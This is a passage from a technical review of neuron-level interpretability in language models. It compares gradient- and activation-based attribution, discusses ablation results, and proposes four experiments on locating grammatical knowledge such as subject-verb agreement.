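$$u\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial u} = u\,s\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a} = a\,g = s\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial s}.$$

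The same holds for integrated gradients when one factor moves from zero and the other stays fixed. So any difference must come from something else in the implementation, such as measuring the gate before its nonlinear function is applied.

*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (January 2026) gives the clearest comparison of methods allowed to change the same number of neurons. Each could change 100, about 0.03% of the feed-forward neurons in the smaller models. The paper's own method, NeuronLLM, identifies neurons that help or hinder a task. It computes integrated gradients of the right option's probability relative to the other three, which excludes neurons that raise or lower all four options equally. It also shuffles the options three times and adds up the scores, so a neuron that just favours "A" gets a low total. To lower performance, it silences helpful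 neurons and doubles harmful ones.

Two of the four tasks, recognising names and identifying types of phrase, are also among Zhao and colleagues' linguistic tasks. The table gives the fall in accuracy as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy, so a fall from 60% to 30% counts as 50. A dash means accuracy rose.

| Selection | Llama 2 7B: names | Llama 2 7B: phrases | Baichuan 2 7B: names | Baichuan 2 7B: phrases | Llama 2 13B: names | Llama 2 13B: phrases |
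|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronLLM | 53.3 | 35.2 | 63.6 | 50.3 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| Query-relevant neurons | 48.9 | 9.4 | 2.9 | 47.2 | – | 12.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 23.7 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 47.2 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| Highest activation | 0.0 | 1.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Random | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | 1.5 |

NeuronLLM's lead is somewhat inflated, because the paper tries different proportions of helpful and harmful neurons and reports the best result. With helpful neurons alone, the average fall over all four tasks in Llama 2 7B was 42%, compared with 51% for the best mixture. The 42% fall is still far larger than the falls from methods based on activation or chance. NeuronLLM also needed only five examples per task to select its neurons.

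Oddly, query-relevant neurons, knowledge neurons and a third attribution method that the table omits all lowered Baichuan 2's accuracy on phrases by exactly 47.2%. The methods may have picked mostly the same neurons. Or the model may have started giving the same letter every time, which would score about 25%. A fall from 47.3% to 25% is a relative fall of about 47%. In that case, the neurons would matter for answering multiple-choice questions in general, and the result would not be evidence about phrases.

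Silencing the neurons selected by attribution does harm, while silencing the same number of neurons with the highest activations does not. This result is less surprising than it seems, because an attribution estimates the effect of silencing a neuron, which is what ablation measures. Selecting neurons by highest activation also uses no information about the task, and the strongest neurons on a film review may be the strongest on any text. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, used labelled examples to choose their skill neurons by activation, and disturbing those neurons did hurt performance. A fair comparison would give both methods the same labelled examples and the same number of neurons, which neither study does.

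### General damage and spare neurons

If silencing a set of neurons lowers performance, the model depends on them in some way, at least under the test conditions, but it is hard to say what for. In Llama 3.1, silencing the culture neurons removed 80% of the model's above-chance performance on culture, but also 44% of its above-chance performance on common sense. In Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 67% and 8%. The selected neurons were therefore fairly specialised in Gemma, while silencing them in Llama did much more general damage. A few of the common-sense questions concern culture, but that can hardly explain a 44% loss in only one of the models.

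Comparing related groups of neurons is more convincing than comparing selected neurons with random ones. Yamamoto and colleagues also selected neurons for eight individual countries and ranked 16 cultures by how much accuracy each lost. Silencing the neurons for Mexico hurt questions about Mexico most (an average rank of 1.2 over six models), followed by questions about Spain (3.8). Silencing the neurons for China or South Korea hurt questions about that country most in every model, though the pattern for Iran was weaker. If the damage were general, the culture most affected would not change with the neurons silenced. The equivalent test for grammar would be to silence neurons for subject-verb agreement and check that agreement suffers more than, say, the choice of pronouns, and then do the reverse.

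The opposite error is also possible, because a model may lose little accuracy when other neurons can take over from the silenced ones. The culture study contains some indirect evidence of this in Gemma 3 12B. Yamamoto and colleagues repeated their selection with a different benchmark, about etiquette, which again selected 1,347 of the original 8,087 neurons. Silencing only these lowered accuracy on the first benchmark by 9.0 points, and silencing only the other 6,740 lowered it by 12.8. If the two groups worked independently, silencing both would lower accuracy by about 21.8 points, but it fell by 26.3. Each group seems to have partly compensated when only the other was silenced, but accuracy alone can't confirm this, because many answers may have been just above the point at which they change.

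Self-repair of this kind may also partly explain why silencing the number neurons in BERT had such a small effect. To find out, one would have to silence the plural neuron together with any others that still favour plural determiners once it is silenced.

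## Experiments that would settle the question

Existing studies don't show whether gradients reveal more about grammar than the model's own answer does, and they don't compare ways of choosing neurons in a model where the location of a grammatical rule is certain. The four experiments below would do both. They are original proposals, although published studies have carried out parts of each. All four take the gradient of the difference between two fixed logits, such as "are" minus "is". This keeps the model's confidence out of the gradient and ensures that the choice of target doesn't reveal the right answer.

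### Adding gradients to what the model already shows

The first experiment trains a series of probes, each with more information than the one before, to choose the right verb for an unfinished sentence such as "The key to the cabinets". The sentences cover all four combinations of singular and plural for the two nouns, so the number of the noun nearest the verb doesn't predict the right answer. A second set of sentences tests facts in the same format. After "The city of Lyon is in", the candidates are always "France" and "Italy", and half of the cities are in each country. For each sentence in the first set, the researcher picks a city for which the model's margin between the two answers is about the same size, so that the model is similarly confident in both sets.

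The sentences have to be hard enough for the model to make mistakes. If it picks the right verb 99% of the time, its logits alone give 99% accuracy, and nothing else can add much. Using sentences with several misleading nouns before the verb, or a smaller model, should bring accuracy down to about 80%.

For each sentence, the researcher records the activations $a$ and gradients $g$ of a few hundred neurons at the last word before the verb. Drawing the neurons at random from every layer favours neither signal. The full probe is

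$$\log\frac{P(\text{are})}{P(\text{is})} = \beta_0 + \beta_z\cdot z + \beta_a\cdot a + \beta_s\cdot \mathrm{sign}(a) + \beta_g\cdot g + \beta_p\cdot(a\odot g),$$

where $z$ contains the two logits, $a\odot g$ is each neuron's activation times its gradient, and the $\beta$s are weights that the probe learns. The simplest probe uses only $z$. Each later one adds the next term, and the last step can also include NeurGrad, the gradient times the sign of the activation. Three explanations of the existing results predict different gains in accuracy:

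| Added to the probe | Gradients carry extra knowledge | Gradients restate the model's answer | Activation signs explain NeurGrad's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Possible gain | Possible gain | Gain from activations, signs or both |
| Activation signs | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | Gain from activations, signs or both |
| Gradients | Gain | No gain | No gain |
| Products | Possible gain | No gain | No gain |

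Comparing grammar with facts tests Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that gradients are better at capturing undertrained knowledge. If they are right, adding gradients should help more with the cities than with the verbs.

If gradients improved the results, another run would be needed with activations from later layers added, because gradients can copy information from those layers. If the gain then disappeared, the later activations would also contain the information, though gradients would still be a convenient way to read it.

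Several controls are necessary. The probe with only the logits learns its own threshold, so it shows how well the model would do after recalibration. This matters for models that favour one answer, as Llama2-7B may have done on error detection. The researcher can shuffle the new values between sentences and retrain the larger probe to check that it doesn't improve just because it has more weights. Assigning random labels to the nouns, as in the control tasks described earlier, measures how much the probe can memorise. Test sentences should use nouns that never appear in training. An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much a probe can learn from the words alone.

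### How many sentences?

Many published differences between gradient and activation probes are only one or two percentage points, so the experiment should be able to detect a two-point difference. Suppose two probes disagree on 10% of the items. Each item has only two possible answers, so exactly one probe is right whenever they disagree. A two-point difference therefore means that only the better probe is right on 6% of the items, and only the other is right on 4%.

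Score these items +1 and −1, and all others 0. The average score is 0.02 and the variance is $0.10 - 0.02^2 = 0.0996$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the average must be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors from zero, which requires

$$n = \frac{2.80^2\times 0.0996}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}950$$

items. With the 1,000 test questions per task that Zhao and colleagues used, the chance of detecting such a difference would be only about 52%. A one-point difference would take about 7,800 items. If the probes disagreed on 20% of the items, even a two-point difference would take about 3,900.

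These figures assume the items are independent, but sentences from the same template may be correlated. If ten sentences share each subject noun and their scores correlate at 0.1, the test needs $1 + 9\times0.1 = 1.9$ times as many sentences, or about 3,700. A single BLiMP set has 1,000 pairs, so researchers would have to combine several sets or write new sentences.

Part of this experiment has been done, but no one appears to have published the whole series. *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* studies activations, not gradients, in Qwen3. It groups the most selective neurons into clusters, some specific to one area of language and others more general. Zhao and colleagues compared gradients with activations, but on multiple-choice questions and without first giving the probe the model's logits.

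### Keeping the grammar and changing the output

A neuron that predicts "are" may respond to plural subjects or just be part of the process that outputs "are". The second experiment separates these by choosing neurons on one version of the task and testing them on others. Using English sentences with "is" and "are", the researcher chooses three sets of equal size, one by activation, one by gradient and one by their product. The new versions might use:

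- other verbs, such as "was" and "were";
- a question about whether the subject is singular or plural, with the letters for the two answers swapped on half of the items;
- a language such as Spanish or Russian;
- a different construction, such as "The keys that the guard dropped".

Each set should get two scores on the new version, one from the original classifier and one from the same neurons after the classifier has relearned which direction of each neuron predicts which answer. If the first score is far below chance and the second is high, the neurons still carry the information but their direction has reversed. The robustness measure described earlier can't detect this reversal.

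A more demanding test gets the model to output the wrong answer on purpose. The prompt gives examples in which every verb is wrong, such as "The dogs barks" and "The girl sing". If the model follows the pattern, it will continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", although the subject is still plural. Suppose neuron D detects plural subjects and neuron W directly pushes the output towards "are". Their values after "The keys to the cabinet" might be:

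| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with wrong verbs |
|---|---|---|
| D: activation | 2 | 2 |
| D: gradient for "are" over "is" | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| D: product | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| W: activation | 2 | 0 |
| W: gradient for "are" over "is" | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| W: product | +0.8 | 0 |

D's activation stays the same because the subject hasn't changed, but its gradient reverses because later layers now turn a plural subject into "is". W's gradient stays the same because its output vector still points towards "are", but its activation falls because the model is about to output something else. In both neurons, the product of activation and gradient changes with the output.

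If gradients represent grammar independently of the output, the neurons they select should still indicate the subject's number, perhaps with the direction reversed for the whole set. If gradients track the output text, the same neurons should predict the word the model produces, even when it is wrong. For a set chosen by activation, the result depends on the balance between neurons like D and neurons like W. It may also vary by layer, since the model might work out the correct verb first and reverse it only in the last few layers.

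The analysis should include only sentences on which the model follows the pattern, and it should add a control prompt with the same examples but correct verbs. Even then, "responds to plural subjects" and "responds to subjects that take *have*" would be indistinguishable for ordinary nouns. The pronoun "I" separates them because it is singular but takes "have".

Researchers could also test whether a change to the neurons has the right consequences. Niu and colleagues describe a similar test for edited facts. If an edit changes a man's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also change the city where he studied from Dublin to Boston. They report that editing methods succeed about 90% of the time on reworded statements but only about 50% on such consequences. For grammar, researchers could copy activations from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular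 subject. This should make the model more likely to predict both "are" as the verb and "themselves" later in the sentence.

A further check is to compare the sets chosen on different versions. If each contains 100 of a model's 100,000 neurons, two unrelated sets share 0.1 neurons on average, so an overlap of 20 would be substantial. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) is a useful precedent. It applies a five-step test to neurons linked with false answers, using two models and three sets of questions, and finds that a selected set can predict the behaviour and affect it when changed, yet fail stricter tests of whether only those neurons would do. A low overlap would therefore be evidence against calling either set the place where the model stores the rule, though it wouldn't prove that either was useless.

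Kryvosheieva and colleagues have measured how much the sets of neurons selected by activation for agreement overlap between languages, and Zhao and colleagues have changed the answer words for a gradient probe on paraphrases. Testing both activations and gradients on agreement, while varying the language and the answer words, would show which signal carries over better.

### Changing equal sets of neurons

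The third experiment tests whether the model uses the neurons that each of three methods selects. The methods use the same labelled sentences and must select the same number of neurons from every layer, for example 20 from each of 32 layers, or 640 in total. The activation method selects neurons whose activations differ most reliably between singular and plural subjects. The gradient method selects those with the largest average gradients, and the third method uses the activation difference multiplied by the gradient.

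Matching the layers is important because scoring methods can select neurons from different layers. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) compared eight methods on facts, taking the top ten feed-forward neurons from each in GPT-2 and Llama. A method based on increases in probability chose neurons from layers 23 to 31, while two others chose from layers 17 to 31. If one set of neurons does more damage than another, the reason may be its layers rather than the signal used to select it.

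The type of intervention also favours particular methods. To a first approximation,

$$\Delta m \approx \begin{cases} -a\,g & \text{after silencing the neuron}\\ g & \text{after raising its activation by 1}\\ (a' - a)\,g & \text{after copying in its activation } a' \text{ from the paired sentence.}\end{cases}$$

Plain gradients should therefore do well when every neuron shifts by the same amount, and products should do well when neurons are silenced or swapped. In one such comparison, Zhao and colleagues chose 1, 4 or 16 neurons in Llama2-7B for each of 1,000 factual prompts and shifted them by up to 1. Neurons chosen by NeurGrad raised the right answer's probability more than neurons chosen by plain gradients, integrated gradients or a method based on log-probabilities. But NeurGrad is meant to predict the effects of small shifts, and integrated gradients and the log-probability method were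 limited to neurons that raise the answer's probability. Shifting, silencing and swapping every set of neurons would show whether the ranking of methods depends on the intervention.

Silencing equal numbers of neurons can also cause unequal disturbance. Silencing a neuron with an activation of 20 changes the running state far more than silencing one at 0.1. The researcher should therefore measure the total change, $\lVert\sum_i \delta_i v_i\rVert$, where $\delta_i$ is the change in a neuron's activation and $v_i$ is its output vector. The random control sets should come from the same layers and cause about the same total change. A tougher control uses neurons that have high attributions on an unrelated task, such as choosing the right tense.

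Accuracy alone isn't enough to measure the effect on agreement. Let $M_p$ be the margin for "are" over "is" after a plural subject and $M_s$ the same margin after a singular one. The model's sensitivity to number is $M_p - M_s$, and its bias towards "are" is $(M_p + M_s)/2$. For example:

| | $M_p$ | $M_s$ | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | +4 | −4 | 8 | 0 |
| Set X silenced | +2 | −6 | 8 | −2 |
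| Set Y silenced | +2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |

Accuracy is 100% in all three cases. Silencing X makes "are" less likely everywhere, but the model still distinguishes singular from plural as well as before. Silencing Y halves that distinction. When Niu and colleagues silenced BERT's plural neuron, the correct determiner became less likely before plural nouns, which either effect could explain.

The main test is whether changing the chosen neurons also reduces sensitivity in constructions not used to choose them, such as questions ("Are the keys...") and "there is" sentences, without impairing the model's handling of tense and facts. If gradients identify neurons that the model uses for agreement in general, changing the gradient set should have that effect. If they mainly identify neurons that promote particular verbs, changing those neurons should shift the bias but not the sensitivity. If activations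 identify the right neurons but gradients don't, only changing the activation set should have that effect.

Interactions between neurons could still hide the answer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated the search for knowledge neurons on 20 factual prompts, in the last layer of a model with 3,072 neurons per layer. Several of the same neurons scored highly on almost every prompt, so they can't each store a particular fact. Silencing the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The paper concludes that these neurons route information and push the output towards function words, and that removing them lets facts from the attention blocks reach the output.

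This result is surprising because silencing any one neuron with a positive integrated gradient should lower the probability. Either the 20 neurons interacted strongly or the ranking included neurons with negative scores. To tell which, researchers should separate the neurons that support the answer from those that oppose it, then silence the neurons in each group individually and together.

Researchers can estimate the interactions in advance with the second-order formula given earlier for groups of neurons. Zhang and Wang note that the work of measuring all pairwise effects grows with the square of the number of components, but computing the total second-order term for one chosen set takes only two backward passes. If that term is about as large as the first-order estimate, the gradients of individual neurons are a poor guide to that intervention, and a failure would be weak evidence about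 knowledge. This check matters more in some models than in others. By the linearity test that Zhao and colleagues used, only 65% of neurons in Qwen2.5-7B were linear, compared with at least 92% in the other six models in their table.

It would also help to test whether the chosen neurons are enough on their own. *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (2024) does this by silencing all the other neurons and counting how often the prediction stays the same. It also runs the reverse test, silencing only the chosen neurons. With natural sentences, it is safer to replace the other neurons' activations with those from the paired sentence than to set them to zero, because zeroing nearly every neuron puts the model in a state it never normally reaches. The result then measures faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour the chosen neurons preserve.

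The closest study is by Arora and colleagues, who developed the Matryoshka method discussed earlier. They ranked neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on four subject-verb agreement tasks, using interventions, attributions and learned selections, and studied how well the rankings transfer between related tasks. Their basic gradient method multiplies the gradient by the difference between two activations. They didn't rank neurons by activation alone or gradient alone. Adding those two rankings and matching the layers would provide much of the third experiment.

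### What researchers have built with known mechanisms

Nobody knows for certain which neurons a method should find in an ordinary trained language model. Researchers therefore build models with a known circuit, the subset of components that carries out the task. Tracr does this by compiling a program into a transformer's weights. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. Their mechanism is known for certain, but these models are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero.

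Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic transformers to follow the same programs. They ran each model on one input while copying in part of its internal state from a run on another, and trained it to respond as the original program would after the same swap. They also swapped the states of parts outside the intended circuit and penalised any effect on the output. Without this penalty, a model could give all the right answers with help from those parts. The collection has 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. The other uses a simplified circuit for identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something.

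Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding methods on the 16 main models. One of them, ACDC, removes connections and checks the effect. *CircuitKIT* (2026) explains that it makes no linear approximation. Edge attribution patching scores each connection with the gradient-based estimate described earlier. ACDC did significantly better than plain edge attribution patching, but not significantly better than a version that uses integrated gradients.

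Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small and suggest that this may explain the poor results. But if every gradient shrank by the same factor, their ranking wouldn't change. The explanation works better if some components of the circuit were on a flat part of the curve and others weren't. That would also explain why integrated gradients did well.

Even for known circuits, which components appear to matter depends partly on the test. When Gupta and colleagues replaced a component's activation with its average, only components inside the circuit affected the output, but when they set activations to zero, components outside it did too. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate, though they also consider setting activations to zero unreliable.

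In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) added eight models to the collection. They trained a neural network on the activations, gradients and layout of connections in 25 models, then used it to find the circuits in 16 others. They measured the chance that the network scored a connection in the circuit higher than one outside it, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The median was 0.946, or 0.926 when the network couldn't pass information between connections, so most of its success didn't depend on modelling interactions. However, these are small test models with known programs.

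None of this directly answers the question about neurons, because the labelled parts are attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. A method could find the right block without identifying which of its neurons matter. Tan and colleagues also note that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, so good results on test models can support a method but can't prove that it works elsewhere.

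Two other approaches work with single neurons. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) took 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after their models' training data ended. For each sentence, they chose feed-forward neurons at random and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model memorised the sentence. They then tested whether five methods, including activations and integrated gradients, could find the chosen neurons.

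All five methods showed some ability to do so. The best was adapted from pruning, which learns what neurons a network doesn't need. Removing the 0.5% of neurons this method chose made Pythia-6.9B forget, on average, 57.7% of the target tokens in text it had memorised during ordinary training. But the same neurons also mattered for other memorised text.

Training only the output vectors gives gradients an advantage over activations. A neuron in the first layer fires exactly as it did before the sentence was planted, and only what it adds to the running state changes. We can therefore identify it as a chosen neuron from its gradient but not from its activation. Later neurons may fire differently because earlier layers have changed. Training only the input vectors would instead favor activations, since it changes when a neuron fires but not its output vector.

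In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) control which part of a model learns from particular data. For chosen tokens, they block the training updates to most of the network, so that only a designated part learns from them. In one experiment, they trained a small model on children's stories with extra feed-forward neurons that were meant to absorb the stories about forests and trees, then deleted those neurons. In another, they directed what a model learned from "California" to a single dimension of the running state. That dimension also came to promote "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", although they hadn't directed those words there. In an experiment on grammar, the designated part might likewise learn more than the intended rule.

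### Planting a rule in chosen neurons

The fourth experiment combines these techniques to plant a grammatical rule that English doesn't have. The made-up word "zo" follows a singular subject and "vi" follows a plural one, as in "The keys to the cabinet vi". The researcher picks a few hundred neurons at random, trains only their weights, and tests the model on nouns that weren't in the training sentences. If the model chooses the right word for these nouns, it has learned something more general than a list of the training nouns. Restoring the original weights should return its choice between "zo" and "vi" to chance.

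The experiment should have three versions, in which training changes only the neurons' input vectors, only their output vectors, or both. If activations are good for finding where neurons detect something and gradients are good for finding where they affect the answer, activations should work better in the first version and gradients in the second. If gradients reveal knowledge wherever it is, they should work well in all three. Neither signal has a built-in advantage in the third version, so a method that fails there would be a poor guide to the rules stored in normally trained models.

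The model should also contain decoys, which the researcher can build by setting weights directly. One group detects the subject's number but has output vectors of zero, so it can't affect anything. Another fires equally strongly in every sentence and always favours "vi". A third consists of two copies of a working neuron, either of which is enough to produce the full effect. After a plural subject, the expected scores are:

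| Group | Activation difference | Gradient | Activation × gradient | Difference × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects number and favours the matching word | High | High | High | High |
| Detects number but has no output | High | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Always favours "vi" | Zero | High | High | Zero |
| Two copies, either sufficient | High | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |

The difference here is between a neuron's activations on the singular and plural sentences. Only the last score picks out the working group and rejects both useless groups, but it misses the copies. Computing the gradient on the singular sentence as well should reveal the copies, because both are off there and switching on either one would affect the answer.

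This experiment could show that a method finds planted rules and isn't misled by known decoys, but not that natural grammar has the same structure. A model that learns agreement from billions of words may spread it over far more neurons, and over attention heads too, or combine it with information about common phrases. The researcher should therefore repeat the experiment with larger planted groups and with rules that training has spread over several layers, to find out when each method stops working.

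### What the results would mean

The table shows what the main possible outcomes would imply about whether knowledge is decodable, used or stored, in the senses introduced at the start.

| Outcome | Decodable | Used | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients add nothing to the option logits | Gradient probes recover the model's answer | Not tested | Not tested |
| Activation signs help, but gradients don't | The information is in the activations, and NeurGrad inherits it through the sign | Not tested | Not tested |
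| Gradients help on new nouns, until the probe also has later activations | Gradients make information from later layers easier to read | Not tested | Not tested |
| A set follows the output when the prompt calls for wrong verbs | The set reveals the chosen word, not the subject's number | It may help to produce the word | No evidence of a stored rule |
| Changing the gradient set alters bias but not sensitivity | No new evidence | The model uses the set to favour certain words | No evidence of an agreement rule |
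| Changing the gradient set reduces sensitivity in new constructions and spares other abilities | No new evidence | The model uses the set for agreement | The set may hold part of the rule |
| Gradients find planted neurons in all three versions and reject the decoys | Not tested | Gradients are a good guide to use in the test models | Gradients can locate stored rules there, which makes it more plausible that they can elsewhere |
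| Gradients find planted rules only when training changed the output vectors | Not tested | Gradients show which neurons can affect the answer | They miss the part of a rule that lies in the input vectors |
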